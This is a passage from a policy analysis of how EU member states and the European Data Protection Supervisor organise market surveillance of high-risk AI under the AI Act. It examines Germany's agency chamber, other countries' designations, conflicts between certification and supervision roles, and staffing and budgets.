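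The German law deals with some of these problems. The chamber accepts no instructions, and its staff answer only to its members while they work for it. The federal president appoints the agency's president and vice-presidents, which is one of the procedures the Directive allows, and a separate statute regulates their terms of office. The government also argues that an independent body can belong to a larger organisation provided that nobody can instruct or supervise it, and neither judgment seems to rule that out in principle.

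The members' other work is a bigger problem. The same three people run the rest of the agency, and the digital ministry supervises the agency's other work under the AI Act. Someone who depends on a ministry in one role may be reluctant to displease it in another, which is the kind of indirect influence that concerned the Court in the Austrian case. The agency must also promote innovation in AI. It advises public bodies, at their request, on whether a system counts as high-risk, and the ministry responsible has to pay for the advice. The interior ministry could thus pay for advice to the federal police that a system is not high-risk, and the agency's president would later chair the chamber that examines the same system.

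The chamber may also fall short of the Directive's requirements on budget and qualifications. Article 42 requires a separate public budget, but the law only lets the chamber draw on the agency's resources. Article 43 expects members to have experience in data protection in particular, but the chamber's members hold their seats because of their posts in an agency that mainly regulates networks. Given the chamber's task, a court might accept experience in AI or product safety instead, but it would find it harder to overlook the lack of a separate budget.

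The German government considered making the whole agency independent or creating a fully independent department within it. It says it chose the chamber after weighing the legal requirements against practicality, but Article 74(8) does not make independence subject to practicality. The chamber's freedom from instructions appears formally secure, but its organisation probably falls short of Articles 41 to 44 in places. Parliament could correct the most obvious defect by giving the chamber its own budget.

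### What other countries have done

Austria and Malta have leaned towards their data protection authorities. Schmidl's slides for the Austrian authority, *Herausforderungen fuer DSB durch KI VO und Datenregulierung*, describe it as the market surveillance authority for the Article 74(8) systems under the law then in force. In the IDPC's *Interview with MLex* (2025), Malta's commissioner, Ian Deguara, said he expected his office to become the supervisor of some Annex III systems, which he did not specify, in August 2025, alongside the country's digital innovation authority.

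Denmark was late in designating its authorities. Its government had introduced a bill on supervision, but the bill lapsed with the March 2026 election. In August the ministry responsible was still working on the designations and expected to reintroduce the bill in the coming parliamentary year, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The chair of the Danish data ethics council objected that citizens who came across an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain about it.

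For most other countries, the European Commission's list of national contact points is only a rough guide to which authority supervises the Article 74(8) systems, because a contact point does not have to supervise them itself. Ireland's contact point is a minister and so cannot. In April 2026 the list included contact points for eight of the 27 member states, three of them provisionally, and only Luxembourg's was a data protection authority.

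| Country | Body | Role and status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Data protection authority | Supervisor of Article 74(8) systems under the law at the time of the undated slides | Schmidl |
| Malta | Data protection commissioner | Expected supervisor of certain Annex III systems, May 2025 | IDPC |
| Luxembourg | Data protection authority | Contact point, decision pending in April 2026 | European Commission |
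| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Contact point, April 2026 | European Commission |
| Ireland | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Contact point, April 2026 | European Commission |
| Denmark | Not yet decided | Bill awaiting reintroduction, August 2026 | B.T. |

The list shows that few governments followed the board's recommendation that data protection authorities should also act as contact points. Governments more often chose a communications regulator, as Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia did, and Latvia chose its consumer protection authority. These bodies have experience with markets and products, which suggests that Germany's view of the AI Act as product law is fairly common. However, some of them may not be independent enough to supervise the police.

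## Whether a data protection authority can do both jobs

The EU's own institutions and agencies already have a data protection authority with both jobs. Article 74(9) makes the European Data Protection Supervisor the market surveillance authority for about 80 of them, from the European Commission to Europol, the EU's police agency. The only exception is the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. The Supervisor is the closest example of what the board recommended to governments, although so far it has only prepared for its main task under the AI Act.

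### A suggestion to governments

Article 74(9) is much broader than Article 74(8), as Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou point out, because it covers every kind of AI system the EU institutions use. If the Commission filters job applications with AI, the Supervisor checks the software under the AI Act, whereas the government of a national ministry using the same software can leave the check to an ordinary market surveillance authority. The Supervisor presumably checks even the Court of Justice's recruitment software, since hiring staff is not judicial work.

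Wojciech Wiewiórowski (2026) recalled in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech to a European Parliament working group on 4 March, that many early commentators had seen the EU legislators' choice of his office as "a suggestion to Member States". He said member states had nevertheless chosen differently, mainly because of the scope of "the market". He did not explain the phrase, but he probably meant that his office supervises a small group of public bodies, which mostly use AI, while a national authority must also deal with the companies that sell it.

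The suggestion was never strong. Recital 156 justifies the choice by the "specific nature" of the EU institutions and adds that it does not affect whom member states designate. The legislators also had few alternatives. The AI Office, for instance, is part of the Commission, one of the institutions to be supervised. Wiewiórowski did not overstate the point, since his speech, unlike the board's press release, mentioned the alternative in Article 74(8).

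### Certifying a system and then policing it

The Supervisor has been the institutions' data protection authority for two decades and keeps that role alongside market surveillance. The AI Act also makes it the notified body for the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, so it assesses them before an institution uses them, unless the Act lets the institution rely on its own internal checks.

Suppose Frontex, the EU's border agency, buys a system that compares travellers' faces with a watchlist, and the Supervisor certifies it. A year later, the system starts mistaking innocent travellers for people on the list. The Supervisor must now investigate as the market surveillance authority, and it may discover that the system never met the requirements and that its own staff missed this. It therefore has a reason to blame the way Frontex used the system, or to investigate less thoroughly.

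Rejecting the board's advice does not remove this conflict, because any authority a government designates under Article 74(8), including Germany's new chamber, also has to certify some of the biometric systems it supervises.

The Supervisor's plan for 2026 and 2027, *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026), acknowledges that holding both roles "poses additional challenges". The office promises internal safeguards, a transparent procedure for decisions and appeals, and a separation between certification and market surveillance "when required", which leaves the office to judge how much separation it needs. In March 2026 it had not yet set these measures up.

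So far the office has mainly separated its data protection work from its AI Act work. In October 2024 it created an AI unit, which Wiewiórowski describes as organisationally independent of the data protection staff. But according to the Supervisor's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), this one unit is preparing for both market surveillance and certification, so it does nothing by itself to solve the Frontex problem. Both sides of the office also answer to Wiewiórowski.

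He told the working group that his office might change its rules of procedure to cover how its data protection and AI Act staff cooperate, including their access to confidential information. In its data protection role, the office has put itself on the list of fundamental rights authorities for the EU institutions, along with the European Ombudsman and the body that oversees European political parties. Its data protection staff may therefore have to make a formal request under Article 77 for documents that their colleagues in the AI unit already hold.

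The more strictly the Supervisor separates its two roles, the more it resembles two authorities, which weakens the argument that a single authority needs to gather the facts only once. It can still prevent contradictory orders because one person is responsible for both roles, but doing so makes each role less independent of the other.

### What the office has done so far

The Act's bans on certain AI practices took effect on 2 February 2025. Before then, the office wrote to the institutions asking them to look for banned practices, stop any they found and report back. None reported any, but this is only mildly reassuring because the institutions were judging themselves.

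Every institution has also appointed correspondents to a network that the office created for advice and training on the Act. Some correspondents are lawyers and others have a technical background. The network met twice in 2025 and again in February 2026.

With the correspondents' help, the office surveyed the AI that the institutions use or plan to use. It published the results on 4 December 2025 as a preliminary *High-Risk AI Systems Mapping Report in European Institutions, Agencies and Bodies* (2025). EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions* calls the survey one of the first by any market surveillance authority under the Act. The survey found more than one hundred AI systems in use or under development, not all of them high-risk. Potentially high-risk uses were most common in security, borders and justice, and in recruitment and employment.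 Institutions used AI more often than they developed it, and many relied on ready-made products.

Participation was voluntary, so the true number is probably higher. The office already expects in its plan to supervise "hundreds" of systems. The mapping report also found that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, dominated overall, but other kinds of machine learning dominated among the potentially high-risk systems. An authority that learned about AI mainly from chatbots would therefore be poorly prepared to supervise those systems.

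Some systems involve both an EU institution and national authorities, such as when a member state supplies the data and an EU agency runs the system. The office says such cases need legal clarification. If the German federal police sent face images to a system run by Europol, the Supervisor would oversee Europol's part under both the AI Act and data protection law. In Germany, the chamber and the federal data protection commissioner might each have a claim to oversee the rest. If Germany had followed the board's advice, there would be two supervisors instead of three.

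In October 2025 the office launched a pilot "sandbox", in which institutions can test AI systems under its guidance before using them. Wiewiórowski (2026) reported in *Annual Report 2025*, a speech to the Parliament's civil liberties committee on 7 May, that fifteen institutions had asked to take part. The pilot is also meant to show whether the office could run a full sandbox "with its current technical and human capabilities", as he had put it in March. The pilot adds to the conflict between roles, because the office may advise an institution on a system, certify the system and later investigate it. Germany's Federal Network Agency faces much the same objection over its advice to public bodies.

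Staff have also made study visits, not inspections, to Frontex and Europol to prepare for supervising them. The office already has experience enforcing data protection law in this field. In 2025 it reprimanded Frontex and audited two large EU databases, the Visa Information System and Eurodac, which holds the fingerprints of asylum seekers. In March 2024 it also found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules, and it closed the case in 2025 after the Commission fixed the problem. Few new market surveillance authorities will start with a comparable record of enforcement against powerful public bodies.

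The Supervisor's office has so far only prepared for its role under the AI Act. It has not enforced the rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply. In May 2026, before the EU postponed those rules, Wiewiórowski still expected them to start in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that transparency rules and the enforcement of the bans did begin on 2 August 2026. The Supervisor's website already has a page for complaints under the Act, so its first cases may well come from those complaints.

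### Staff and money

The Supervisor's budget for 2025 was €26,973,970, about 11% more than in 2024. The office attributes most of the increase to its new work on AI and cybersecurity and to the needs of data protection. For 2026 it asked for considerably more and received about half.

| | Requested for 2026 | Granted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in budget | 27% | 13.7% |
| New staff | 26 posts | 12 posts for officials, including 5 for the board, and 5 contract agents |

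These figures cover the whole office, including the secretariat it provides for the board, so they do not show how many people work on AI. Only seven of the new officials' posts were for the Supervisor's own work, which includes data protection, cybersecurity and advice on legislation as well as AI. The office says it needs to secure enough staff, technical equipment and money before it can do the job. It did not spend its whole 2025 budget, partly because more posts than expected were vacant, which suggests that recruitment is a difficulty as well as money.

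The office's older work is growing too. According to Agence Europe, it received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 the year before, and linked the rise to growing use of automated and AI-based tools. Most of the complaints fell outside its remit. Admissible complaints rose by a more manageable 23%, to 133, but the office still has to read the other 2,592. It also answered 145 requests for advice on EU legislation, almost 50% more than in 2024.

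A further weakness, unrelated to AI, is the long wait for the Parliament and the Council to appoint or reappoint a Supervisor. Wiewiórowski's five-year term began in December 2019, and he was still in office in early December 2026, nearly two years after it should have ended. The Supervisor oversees both institutions, so the delay is not ideal for an office whose main qualification is its independence.

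### Experience in the national authorities

The Supervisor oversees only public institutions, and most of these buy their AI from others. Ireland provides more useful evidence of how a data protection authority deals with developers. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced on 25 September that it had examined about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. They came from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, and ranged from large language models to face recognition. The authority's staff read thousands of pages of risk assessments and technical documents, often before a product reached the European market.

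This supports the board's claim of expertise, at least for Ireland. The authority knows how to question a developer about a complicated product, a skill that a market surveillance authority also needs. However, the work was voluntary for the companies, separate from formal investigations, and ended mostly in recommendations. The Data Protection Commission calls it a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". The commission's questions were about data protection, and the customers were not police forces. Ireland is also unusual because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters there. A data protection authority in a smaller market may never have examined a large language model before its launch.

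Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou are less optimistic about capacity. They accept that data protection authorities have dealt with AI's risks to fundamental rights for longer than market surveillance authorities have. But they warn that data protection authorities already struggle to enforce data protection law and have so far done little to enforce the Law Enforcement Directive. They question whether these authorities can take on the AI Act without more resources. They give no figures for staff or budgets, so it is unclear from their account how severe the shortage is or which countries it affects most.

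The remark about the Directive weakens the board's case the most, because that case rests largely on these authorities' experience. If they have rarely used their powers over police data, they have less experience than the board implies. Another authority would not necessarily do better, since most would have no experience of police data at all.

Product regulators also have little experience of AI. According to Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, before the Act member states did not typically use market surveillance authorities to enforce legal obligations on AI. The Netherlands was an early exception, setting up AI supervision within its digital infrastructure authority in October 2023 with money from the Commission and technical help from UNESCO. The German government was right that data protection authorities lack experience of product regulation, and the Supervisor acknowledges in its plan that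 it must expand its expertise to include product safety. But a regulator with that experience may still not know how to test an AI system.

Article 70 of the Act requires an authority's staff to understand AI, computing, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and technical standards. Data protection authorities and product regulators probably each lack some of this expertise. A data protection authority would mainly have to hire engineers and product-safety specialists, while a product regulator would need people who understand fundamental rights and how the police use data.
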